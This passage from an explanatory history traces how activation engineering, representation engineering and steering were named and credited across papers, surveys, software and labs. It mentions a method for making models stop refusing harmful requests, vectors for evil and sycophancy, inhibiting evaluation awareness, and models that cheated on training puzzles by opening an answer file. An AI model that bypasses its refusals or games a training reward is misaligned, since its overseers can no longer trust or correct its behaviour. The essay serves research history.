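Zou's group knew about activation addition before publishing. Hendrycks had commented on the May post, and the RepE paper reuses the "Love" and "Hate" prompts. This is good evidence of influence. But Zou and colleagues also listed an ActAdd variant as a baseline in their TruthfulQA results, so they probably weren't trying to hide where the idea came from.

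The contrast vector is the part of the RepE paper closest to Turner's work, and the method Turner's group has the best claim to have influenced. Like ActAdd, it is a difference between two prompts' activations, so it belongs in the row of the early ActAdd table where ActAdd was the only method. Unlike ActAdd's vector, a contrast vector changes with each input. Burns and colleagues had also used contrast pairs in 2022, so neither group could claim the general idea of comparing paired texts.

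The evidence indicates that Turner's group published first and that Zou's group drew on its work, but not that Zou's group passed the work off as its own.

### The dispute of April 2024

Six months later, the RepE team complained in turn that a forum post had failed to credit them. In late April 2024, Andy Arditi and several colleagues had posted research on refusal, a chatbot's practice of declining harmful requests. The post told readers how to cite it but didn't cite the RepE paper.

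Hendrycks replied with a message from Zou, who said that Section 6.2 of the RepE paper "shows exactly this" and pointed to a demonstration in the paper's code repository. The comment now ends with a request that the work be cited. Arditi notes in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies* that somebody added this request later without marking the change. Arditi's first reply was therefore a response to what looked like an accusation of duplicating earlier work, and it makes less sense next to the edited comment.

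The RepE authors were making three separate complaints, and the evidence for them differs.

The post should have cited RepE, and Arditi accepted this criticism. Arditi apologised for leaving out a related-work section, took responsibility, and said the team had always planned to cite RepE in a full paper. On 29 April, the team added a related-work section that included RepE and removed the post's citation instructions so that nobody would mistake it for an academic paper.

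Arditi's team denied, both before and after the apology, that the post repeated a result from RepE. In Section 6.2, Zou and colleagues had made a single model refuse harmful requests more reliably, whereas Arditi's main result was a way to stop models refusing while keeping their answers coherent. The RepE demonstration did get a model to stop refusing, but only for one prompt on one model, and Arditi's team hadn't known about it because the paper didn't report it.

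Zou answered that getting past refusal only required reversing the sign of the vector, and that either experiment supported the post's central claim. Reversing the sign is simple arithmetic, but its effect on a model has to be tested. Arditi reported that his team had tried it and couldn't consistently stop refusals without making the answers less coherent. Zou and his coauthors had a good claim to have published closely related work first, but they didn't show that they had already published the post's main result.

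In a second message, Zou wrote that knowingly failing to cite the most closely related experiments is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct, but accepted that the standards for a blog post are weaker. Hendrycks added that members of the two teams had discussed the RepE paper months earlier.

Arditi had said that the team "examined Section 6.2 carefully" before writing the post, so the team knew about the paper when it left out the citation. Arditi later explained that they had read the section to check that their findings were different. The omission looks careless, because readers would want to know about a paper that the team had to check for overlap, but it isn't evidence of copying. The team described its disagreement with the RepE authors openly and added the citation within days.

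Other forum users mostly took a middle position. One, who knew the post's authors, thought they had credited others poorly at first but had since fixed it, and that the plagiarism accusations were wrong. Another, who had published an earlier post on bypassing refusal, considered the new work original compared with both that post and RepE, but agreed that a paper should cite RepE. Hendrycks's comment quickly fell to −18 votes, and he objected that people were downvoting it to hide an embarrassing mistake.

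Part of this argument was about the names. One commenter listed a way of building the change into the model's weights among the post's new contributions. A RepE author replied that the RepE paper had edited weights too, "that's why it's called RepE instead of ActE". The commenter correctly pointed out that the RepE paper's LoRRA changes weights through training, while the post's method calculates the change directly. Still, the reply is one of the plainest explanations of why the RepE authors wanted a name that didn't refer only to activations.

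Hendrycks also argued that if researchers can claim credit for a forum post without describing earlier work, everyone has reason to post daily notes to claim each idea. He was willing to treat forum posts as rough drafts, provided that the people who wrote them didn't expect citations. This is sensible, and it helps the case for counting the May 2023 post, because Turner's group had covered related work in the post's appendix. That post came much closer to Hendrycks's standard than Arditi's did at first.

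Hendrycks also said that the RepE paper was clearly prior work because it had been available in a standard format for more than six months. When RepE appeared, the ActAdd paper had been out for six weeks and the May post for less than five months. Under a six-month minimum, Zou and colleagues would not have had to cite either one, but they cited both.

The dispute eased after Neel Nanda, the senior researcher on Arditi's project, agreed that RepE was highly relevant and said he would cite it. Hendrycks wrote that this would resolve the matter if the coverage was fair. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models*, came out in June 2024. It cites Zou and colleagues alongside Turner's and Rimsky's groups for showing that directions can steer a model's output. It cites Zou and colleagues again, with Burns and Rimsky, for contrast pairs. It credits the method of taking the difference between averages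 to Rimsky and two other sources but not to the RepE paper, although Zou and colleagues had also tested that method.

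## Which name later papers and surveys adopted

The refusal paper cited both groups, but its title used neither group's name for the methods. Researchers who survey these methods or propose new ones usually have to pick a name. Since 2024, their choice has depended partly on whether they include methods that change a model's weights and partly on which earlier papers they start from.

### Surveys that chose representation engineering

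Two surveys from February 2025 use "representation engineering" for the whole family of methods, but they set its limits differently.

Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, keep the RepE paper's structure, dividing the approach into reading and control. They describe it as using contrasting inputs to detect and edit a model's representations of concepts such as honesty. Reading includes linear probes, even if the model is never changed. They classify activation steering as control and say it mostly means inserting vectors between layers while the model runs.

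The survey cites about 260 works and includes a table of 40 methods, listing the part of the model each one changes, its goal and a rough ranking of its performance. The methods fall into groups such as fixed vectors (including ActAdd and CAA), vectors whose strength varies with the input, alternatives to fine-tuning, and methods based on sparse autoencoders.

Bartoszcze and colleagues list 40 representation engineering methods, one of which is itself called "RepE". That entry covers only the procedure that finds a direction with PCA, while LoRRA, which comes from the same paper, is listed separately. "RepE" can therefore mean the field or one method within it, depending on context. Adopting Zou's name for the field didn't commit Bartoszcze and colleagues to preferring Zou's method, and they report that studies comparing the simple vector methods found CAA the most reliable.

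The surveys' scope is loose in places. For example, they include GRATH, a method in which a model writes its own training data about truthfulness and developers then fine-tune it on that data. Because the training target is text rather than an internal representation, GRATH looks like ordinary fine-tuning under the 2023 definition.

The other survey is stricter. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, count a method as RepE if it changes a model's internal representations to influence how the model behaves in relation to a chosen concept. They collected information from more than 130 papers and explain how they found them:

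1. They started with the RepE paper, the ActAdd paper and the ITI paper, and looked for later work that cited them.
2. They searched for four phrases, including "Activation Steering" and "Representation Engineering", each combined with three terms for language models or neural networks.
3. They checked the citations of the relevant papers.

They searched in September 2024 and claim full coverage only through August 2024. They didn't search for the phrase "activation engineering", although they list it as another name for RepE. They probably still found most of the work that uses the term by following citations of the ActAdd paper.

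Wehner and colleagues included a paper only if it identified how an already trained language model represents a concept, changed the model's intermediate representations, and controlled its behaviour by doing so. This excludes work that only reads activations. A lie detector that only computes a score is therefore representation engineering for Zou's group and for Bartoszcze and colleagues, but not for Wehner and colleagues. The exclusion is surprising because one of the main advantages of the name "representation engineering" over "activation engineering" was that it covered reading.

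Wehner and colleagues had a different reason for choosing it. They acknowledge that people also call the field activation steering, but they wanted a name that covers controlling representations by changing weights. Their framework treats every method as two steps:

identification: RI(M, S) → o

control: RC(F, o, M, x) → y

Here M is the model and S is a set of texts related to the concept. The result, o, is a "concept operator", usually a vector. The function F uses o to change how the model processes a new input x, giving the controlled output y.

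For ActAdd, S is a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", o is the difference between their activations, and F adds o to the activations for the user's prompt. For LoRRA, F changes the weights instead. The survey calls the first kind of F an "activation steering function" and the second a "weight steering function". It therefore still uses "steering" for the step that changes the model, but more broadly than most steering papers do.

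The survey also divides identification into three families. "Input reading" covers ActAdd, CAA and LAT, which all record activations on chosen texts. The term is easy to misunderstand, since the recordings are used here to build a vector for control. "Output optimisation" covers Subramani's method, which searches for a vector that produces a desired output. "Unsupervised feature learning" mainly means sparse autoencoders.

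### Surveys that chose steering

Ostermann and colleagues use "steering" for the whole family and cite the ActAdd, RepE and ITI papers together as examples of activation steering. They want researchers to treat steering as a way to adapt models, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. They compare all three on eight criteria, such as how much data each needs and how easily developers can undo it.

Ostermann and colleagues divide steering into difference-based, optimisation and dictionary methods. These seem to match the three families in the survey by Wehner and colleagues, though the names differ. The two groups disagree mainly over weights, because Ostermann and colleagues define steering as a change to activations that leaves the weights alone, which excludes LoRRA.

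The next table compares what three of the surveys include. Activation patching, in the last row, means replacing some of a model's activations with those from a different input, usually to find which parts of the model matter for a task.

| Practice | Bartoszcze: RepE | Wehner: RepE | Ostermann: steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector while the model runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only reading activations | Yes | No | No |
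| Changing weights to alter representations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activation patching | Yes | No | No |

The two surveys that use the same name differ on two of the four rows. RepE in the Wehner survey has the same limits as steering in Ostermann's, except in how weights are treated.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers over 200 papers on practical uses of mechanistic interpretability. It puts probing under "localizing", which means diagnosing what a model is doing, and methods such as vector arithmetic under "steering". This is close to the RepE paper's pairing of reading and control, but the survey groups both under mechanistic interpretability instead of RepE. Zou and colleagues had insisted that RepE was not applied mechanistic interpretability.

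*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a fifth survey, by Xue and colleagues (2026), whose title begins "Inference-time model steering". Of the five surveys, the two from 2025 use RepE and the three from 2026 use steering. Five surveys are too few to establish a trend, but they show that survey writers don't all prefer RepE.

### How research papers use the names

A search found no published count of papers using each name by year, which would be the best evidence of which name is more common. Wehner and colleagues plot the number of papers over time but combine work published under both names.

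The papers below are a hand-picked sample from 2025 and 2026, all with some form of "steer" in the title or abstract. They show different ways researchers use the names, but can't show how often researchers use each one.

Several papers define steering as changing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which tests whether steering is reliable enough for practical use, defines "inference-time steering" this way and lists representation engineering (RepE) as one family of steering methods. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also lists RepE as an activation steering method. The Wehner survey does the reverse and treats activation steering as part of RepE.

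Activation steering can include RepE only if "RepE" means adding a reading vector. The RepE methods LoRRA and circuit breakers change model weights, so they don't fit *FaithSteer-BENCH*'s definition. Much of the apparent disagreement about which field contains the other arises because papers use "RepE" for both a field and a method.

*FleetPilot* (2026), which steers models to suit individual users, is closer to Zou and colleagues' usage. It describes activation steering as changing a model's behaviour, and representation engineering as exploring "the monitoring and control of high-level model representations". *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which tests 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonating public figures, likewise credits Turner's group for activation steering and Zou's group for RepE.

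Other papers treat some of the names as synonyms. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) limits steering to "inference-time activation engineering", because some researchers also use the word for prompting. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, write that activation steering is "also known as activation editing". Their own method doesn't add a fixed vector. It picks out at most 100 individual numbers in the activations and scales each one:

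x becomes x + γx

With γ = 0.5, a value of 2 becomes 3 and −2 becomes −3. Adding 1 instead would give 3 and −1. Positive scaling moves each value further from zero, as the piecewise operation in the RepE paper does. "Activation steering" can therefore include operations other than adding αv.

"Steering" alone covers more methods than "activation steering". The method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) changes the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, so the paper uses the longer term "activation-based steering" for methods that work inside the model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) seeks a single account of activation-based interventions and two kinds of fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues' heading "LLM steering" was just as broad.

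Papers that propose or test interventions often have "steering" in their titles, qualified in different ways. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) presents an automated method, while *Fusion Steering* (2025) has the subtitle "Prompt-Specific Activation Control". In *FineSteer*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues separate deciding when to steer from constructing the vector, and call the whole practice "inference-time steering". *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) evaluates steering's broader effects on a model.

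Some papers use steering to learn about models rather than to control them. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) studies how models interpret words such as "some", which can imply "not all". It varies the steering strength gradually, tracks how the interpretation changes from word to word, and describes steering as "a probing tool". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that steering works by changing how likely the model considers a concept before taking the prompt into account.

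The last column of this table lists which of the ActAdd, CAA and RepE papers each one credits, and may not be complete.

| Paper | Name in the title | What the name covers | Credits include |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fusion Steering* | Steering, activation control | Control of activations, tailored to each prompt | ActAdd, CAA |
| *Painless Activation Steering* | Activation steering | A lightweight form of post-training | CAA |
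| *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* | Steering, activation control | Controlling behaviour through activations | ActAdd, RepE |
| *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* | Steering | Changing token scores or activations | CAA, RepE |
| *Why Steering Works* | Steering | Control through activations or weights | ActAdd, CAA |
| Feng and colleagues | Activation steering | Changing activations as the model runs, without extra training | ActAdd, CAA, RepE |
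| *FaithSteer-BENCH* | Inference-time steering | Changing activations without updating weights | ActAdd, CAA, RepE |
| *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* | Steering | Changing activations without updating weights | ActAdd |
| *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* | Activation steering | Methods that control behaviour with internal directions, including RepE | ActAdd, RepE |
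| Ye and colleagues | Activation steering | Adding a vector to activations | ActAdd, CAA |
| *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | LLM steering | Representation-based activation steering | ActAdd, CAA |
| *FleetPilot* | Steering | Changing activations without updating weights | ActAdd, CAA, RepE |
| Hundia and colleagues | Activation steering | Using vectors to change representations as the model runs | ActAdd, CAA |
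| *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* | Activation steering | Control through internal activations | None in the abstract |
| Weng and colleagues | Inference-time steering | Adjusting behaviour without updating weights | None in the abstract |

At least eleven of the fifteen cite the ActAdd paper, ten cite CAA and six cite the RepE paper. Those that cite the RepE paper often cite it for something specific. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, for example, cites it as the source for extracting directions with principal components.

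Papers don't always cite earlier work that used a similar method. Hundia and colleagues build some of their vectors by instructing a model to show a behaviour or its opposite and comparing the activations just before it answers. This closely resembles the RepE paper's use of honest and dishonest instructions. They cite both February 2025 surveys of representation engineering but not the RepE paper, and credit other work for reading activations at that position. Researchers can evidently arrive at much the same procedure through papers on steering.

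### Representation steering

A third name, "representation steering", combines a word from each of the other two. Hundia and colleagues use "activation steering" in their title and "representation steering" in the first line of their abstract, for the same technique. *Why Steering Works* cites *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* cites *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of "representation steering". Stanford NLP's *On representation steering*, the source of the earlier comparison of memory use, also uses the name.

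Even Wehner and colleagues say they focus on "representation steering" when explaining why they exclude methods that change only the numbers going into the model or the token scores coming out.

The name would have suited their survey well because it leaves out work that only reads activations, as they do, and has room for methods that alter representations by changing weights. It is less useful as a compromise between the two original groups. It doesn't cover lie detectors, which some people want under the same name as steering vectors, and it keeps the word "representation" despite the objections of people who prefer "activation" because it assumes little about how models think.

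There is also little sign that writers chose it as a compromise. Hundia and colleagues don't distinguish it from activation steering, and seem to use it as a synonym.

### Whether the choice depends on the kind of work

Surveys don't consistently use "representation engineering". There is only weak evidence that papers about reading a model's representations use that name and that papers proposing an intervention use "steering".

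Some papers about reading representations keep the older word "probe". Kramár and colleagues used it in the title of their paper on detecting misuse of Gemini, and Sadeghi and Becker used "probing" and "steering" for the two operations they compared. Neither paper has "representation engineering" in its title, but these are only two examples.

Hundia and colleagues rely heavily on reading and still call their work steering. Finding the best layer for a steering vector normally takes a lot of trial and error. In their experiments, testing 22 layers at five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour. They asked whether they could predict the best layers by reading the activations already used to build the vectors. At each layer, they scored the positive and negative examples along the difference between their means, and calculated

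d′ = distance between the two average scores / typical spread within each group

The "typical spread" is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. In the earlier example with averages of (4, 5) and (1, 1), the average scores are 5 apart along the plain difference and the spread is about 3.3, so d′ is about 1.5. This is the same 1.5 standard deviations as in the comparison with Fisher's discriminant.

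On multiple-choice questions, they steered only at the three layers with the highest d′ and kept the best one. This recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the full search, with 15 runs instead of 110. When the model wrote free text, the median was between 90% and 100%, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector.

Hundia and colleagues also tested whether an answer's score along the steering direction could show if that answer had the behaviour. For multiple-choice answers, this worked almost perfectly on three behaviours, including hallucination, but was close to guessing on the other two, sycophancy and survival instinct. Results for free text were inconsistent. Zou and colleagues grouped reading and control under the name "representation engineering" with the idea that reading would guide control and then check it. Hundia and colleagues used reading in both ways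 but did not call their own work representation engineering.

The claim about intervention papers is harder to test. A search for papers about "steering" would return steering papers even if papers about "representation engineering" were ten times as common, so the table above can't settle it. There are certainly exceptions. The bibliography of Wehner and colleagues includes three intervention papers from 2024 with "representation engineering" in their titles:

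- *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Representation Engineering*
- *Towards General Conceptual Model Editing via Adversarial Representation Engineering*
- *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*

The third title uses both names, "steering" for the goal and "representation engineering" for the means. The method detects when a model's memory conflicts with the text it is given, then pushes the model to rely on one or the other. "Representation engineering", the wider name, fits well because the method both reads and controls the model's internal representations.

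*Sweep Less, Steer More*, by Hundia and colleagues, cites 32 works. Of these, 17 have a form of "steer" in their titles, and only two, the February 2025 surveys, have "representation engineering". A paper about steering will naturally cite other papers about steering, so these counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. But they show that someone working on steering in 2026 could know "representation engineering" mainly as a name used by surveys.

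## Which name software, laboratories and teachers use

People who learn these methods from software rather than research papers often encounter a different term, "control vector". It seems to have caught on largely through *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a tutorial the programmer Theia Vogel published in January 2024. Vogel steered Mistral-7B, a small open model, into pitching television shows as if it had taken psychedelic drugs.

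### Vogel's tutorial and its library

Vogel took the name "representation engineering" from Zou and colleagues' paper and explained it as calculating a "control vector", which people can read from a model's activations or add to them. Zou and colleagues mainly write about "reading vectors" and "contrast vectors", though Vogel's readers could easily assume that "control vector" also comes from their paper. Vogel mentions Turner's group once, in a parenthesis about "some similar work published in May 2023 on steering GPT-2-XL". An attentive reader can tell from the date that this work came first, but Vogel doesn't say that Turner's group had already named the practice.

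The recipe is close to linear artificial tomography (LAT). Vogel paired prompts such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", subtracted the activations at the last token, and ran PCA on the differences at each layer. A control vector is therefore a list of vectors, one for each layer l:

h_l becomes h_l + αv_l

To make an honesty vector, Vogel took about 300 simple facts from the RepE paper and cut each one off at many points to create more pairs. Computing the vector took just over a minute. Vogel then asked the model what it would tell its boss if it was late for work because of a party the night before.

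| Strength α | Reply |
|---|---|
| 3 | Repeats itself about a global pandemic |
| 2 | Promises to be honest and explain |
| 0 | Apologises and blames "unforeseen circumstances" |
| −0.3 | Admits to staying out late at a "social gathering" |
| −1.5 | Claims the party was a work event |
| −2 | Claims the sky was green |

These are single replies to one question, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it. Still, they make "control" an appealing word. Vogel could also get a plausible lie by telling the model to be untruthful, but a prompt has no setting for making the lie slightly smaller.

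The honesty vector also changed the model's answers about other people. Vogel asked the model whether someone who wanted to know how to avoid prison had honest intentions. It answered yes with the vector added and no with it subtracted, although Vogel had built the vector from instructions about the model's own honesty.

Vogel's definition includes reading, but all the experiments in the tutorial add vectors. In a footnote about using the vectors to check whether a model is lying, Vogel writes, "I didn't try that, yet." The tutorial therefore uses the name "representation engineering" but demonstrates only what Turner's group had called activation engineering.

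Vogel released the code as the repeng library. On its package page, *representation engineering / control vectors*, Vogel asks academic users to cite the RepE paper and notes that some of the code comes from that paper's repository. The request fairly credits the source of the code, but researchers who follow it will cite Zou's group and may never come across Turner's.

According to the Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *repeng*, one list of AI safety tools puts the repeng library under "Representation & Activation Engineering", and another puts it under mechanistic interpretability, the field from which Zou and colleagues wanted to distinguish their own. Theia Vogel's home page now describes it as a "representation engineering / LLM steering library".

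Later writers simplified the origin story. In February 2024, the software blogger Simon Willison recommended Vogel's tutorial and called control vectors "a relatively recent technique". A later tutorial, also called *Representation Engineering*, defines a control vector in nearly the same words as Vogel and describes the October 2023 paper as a breakthrough that "introduced the use of 'control vectors'". Vogel's parenthesis about May 2023 would have corrected that impression. Whichever group one credits with the name, the claim is wrong about the technique, because Subramani's group had added vectors to a language model's activations in 2022.

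### Control vectors and steering vectors in software

The term "control vector" reached many more people through llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. Its developers added support for control vectors, and Vogel added a function to repeng that exports vectors in the format llama.cpp reads. The llama.cpp developers then wrote their own generator. In *Add `cvector-generator` example*, the record of that change, they describe modelling its prompt templates on "the control vector Python implementation", probably repeng.

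In the instructions for llama.cpp's *cvector-generator*, "control vector" means the result of either PCA, the calculation behind LAT, or the mean, the calculation behind contrastive activation addition (CAA). Users select the mean by typing `--method mean`. The developers added the generator on 15 June 2024 and the mean option ten days later, according to the dates in a copy of the repository.

The instructions link to the relevant code changes but not to any paper. In the manual page for llama-server, the control vector option directly follows those for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to customise a model. Mozilla's llamafile, which packages llama.cpp for easier use, also groups the two in *CLI Arguments and Flags*. Someone who learns about control vectors here would take them for a kind of add-on file and not find out who invented them. Hobbyists do share them as add-ons,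 including files that make a model's stories more chaotic.

Llamafile passes these options through to llama.cpp, so Mozilla's use of the term is not independent evidence of its popularity. But the llama.cpp developers have kept working on the feature, and in a later release they added control vector support to the remaining models that lacked it, including Qwen3.5.

"Steering" is more common in tools for vLLM, a program for running models quickly for many users. *EasySteer* calls the practice "LLM steering", and vLLM Hook offers "activation steering" as one of its interventions. In vllm-lens, users add "steering vectors" and record activations by "extracting" them, but the tool has no joint name for the two operations.

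The Steering Vectors library is named after steering, but its developers describe it as software for "steering vectors / representation engineering". They credit the CAA and RepE papers as inspirations but don't list the activation addition (ActAdd) paper, although Turner co-wrote both the ActAdd and CAA papers.

The library's developers treat CAA and RepE as the same programming problem. On the library's *About* page, they explain that the official code for both adds vectors by replacing a model's layers with custom wrappers, so each new type of model needs its own wrapper. Their library instead uses hooks, which are functions that run whenever a layer produces its output, so the model's structure stays unchanged.

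The next table compares how four projects name the vector and whom they credit.

| Project | Name for what it adds | Earlier work it credits |
|---|---|---|
| repeng | Control vector | RepE paper |
| llama.cpp's generator | Control vector | None in its instructions |
| Steering Vectors | Steering vector | CAA and RepE papers |
| Open Concept Steering | Feature | Anthropic's work on features |

The last project, Open Concept Steering, has a different origin from the others. It finds its directions with sparse autoencoders, and its developers were inspired by Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made its chatbot constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. A newcomer who started with this project could wrongly conclude that steering began at Anthropic.

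"Steering" can also mean more than adding vectors. The steering methods in an IBM toolkit include changes to how a model generates text (Miehling et al., 2026). IBM's earlier library had the narrower name *Activation Steering*.

### What the laboratories write

Anthropic named its best-known vectors after what they represent. *Persona vectors*, published on 1 August 2025, describes directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers started with a written description of a trait, had an automated system generate prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, and took the difference between the activations for the two kinds of response. They tested this on two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

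"Persona vectors: Monitoring and controlling character traits in language models" calls adding the vectors "steering" and measuring them "monitoring". The evil vector became active before the model began an evil response, so monitoring could in principle give advance warning. The subtitle closely matches Zou and colleagues' division into reading and control, but the article uses neither "representation engineering" nor "activation engineering".

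The researchers also used the vectors during training, a use the older names don't easily cover. Some training data makes a model worse in unexpected ways. For example, training on flawed maths answers makes it more sycophantic. Subtracting the vector for the unwanted trait after training reversed the change but made the model less capable. So they tried "preventative steering", adding that vector while the model trains on the harmful data.

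A simplified example shows why this can help. Suppose the training data rewards an activation that scores 3 along the evil direction, and the model starts at 0. Normally, training changes the weights until the model reaches 3. If the researchers add the 3 themselves, training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the score returns to 0 when the researchers stop adding the vector. In the experiments, this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

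LoRRA, a method from the RepE paper, trains weights to reproduce a vector's effect, whereas preventative steering adds a vector so that the weights don't learn that effect. "Steering" describes adding the vector well, but the lasting result is a different set of weights, so "representation engineering" may fit better.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, contain a mix of terms. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, has a section on "emotion probes" and another on "inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness", meaning a model's awareness that someone is testing it. The second section follows one on measuring that awareness when the model doesn't mention it, so Anthropic again pairs reading with control. Here the wording is closer to Zou's than to Turner's.

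In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would covertly limit how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helped develop frontier AI models, using methods such as changed prompts and "steering vectors". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that an earlier version described different safeguards. The announcement is good evidence of what Anthropic calls the technique, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic used it.

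Google DeepMind's 2026 paper on detecting misuse of Gemini uses the term "probes" for monitoring. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, by Microsoft researchers, uses the forum's later term for adding vectors, "activation steering". None of these examples comes from OpenAI, so they don't show that the leading laboratories share a vocabulary.

Recent work has stretched the familiar terms further. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic post of 23 November, treat each neuron in certain layers as a steering vector that the model switches on by itself. Such a neuron computes a number a from its input and adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream in proportion:

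h becomes h + aw

Ordinary steering uses the same formula, but a researcher chooses the strength. Shone and Dunlap selected suitable neurons and used them without further training. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026), Booth describes how the interpretability company Goodfire used a probe to penalise cheating during training. The models were supposed to solve maths puzzles without opening a file of answers, but ordinary training rewarded success and taught them to open it almost every time. One heading in the article uses the word "steer" for Goodfire's method, although the method changes the training reward and doesn't add a vector.

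### What newcomers learn about origins

LessWrong's topic page on activation engineering defines the term clearly but collects the forum's own posts. A newcomer could conclude that the practice began there, and would not learn about earlier work such as smile vectors or Subramani's research.

Another introduction on the forum opens with "Representation Engineering (aka Activation Steering/Engineering)" and calls it a new paradigm. The "aka" wrongly suggests that the names are exact synonyms. The author says that the methods leave a model's weights unchanged, but later includes circuit breakers, which change them. The post is more accurate about the order of events, crediting Turner's group with first extracting concept vectors from activations to steer a language model and calling the RepE paper a follow-up.

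*Implementing activation steering* allows even more names. It is a post for people new to "activation/representation steering/engineering/editing", which can be combined into six names. The post explains only how to add a vector, so a beginner would reasonably treat all six as names for that.

One set of course notes states that representation engineering was "pioneered by the Center for AI Safety". Students would conclude that one organisation invented both reading and steering in 2023, which is more than Zou and colleagues claimed in their paper. The notes also mention "control vectors", so students may attribute that term to the Center for AI Safety too.

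News coverage of persona vectors made the method seem to date from 2025. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* begins by reporting that Anthropic "has developed a technique" for monitoring and controlling personality traits. A teaching newsletter, *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, similarly says that researchers "developed a method". The automated system was new, but it extracts vectors by a subtraction already in use, and Anthropic's own article says the extraction builds on earlier research.

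Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recommends Turner and colleagues' paper as "one good citation" for that hypothesis. Readers could wrongly conclude that the idea dates from 2023, although researchers had found directions in word vectors years earlier. Hewitt's experiments also give a reason to distrust the labels on vectors. He trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths, so naming it after any one concept would be inaccurate.

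Scott Alexander's post on the RepE paper prompted Greenblatt's objection about linear probes, but Alexander has since moved towards the older vocabulary. His 2026 glossary, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, starts with linear probes, which he calls "the dumbest possible technique". The glossary puts them under mechanistic interpretability, so its readers could learn about reading directions without learning that anyone had proposed a separate field for it.

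Not recognising a known technique can also make a result look newer than it is. In autumn 2026, a widely read blog post described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved a small model's maths by editing its weights without training, and presented this as a new paradigm. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit was equivalent to a form of activation steering. It pushes activations along a fixed direction v, with a strength that depends on the current activation:

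h becomes h + (u·h)v

Here u is a "sensing vector" that determines how strongly to steer. If u = −v and v has length 1, this is the projection operation from the RepE paper. Astra had built v from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, because the small model tended to get stuck in loops. Once Wang and colleagues recognised the method as steering, they were able to improve it by training u.
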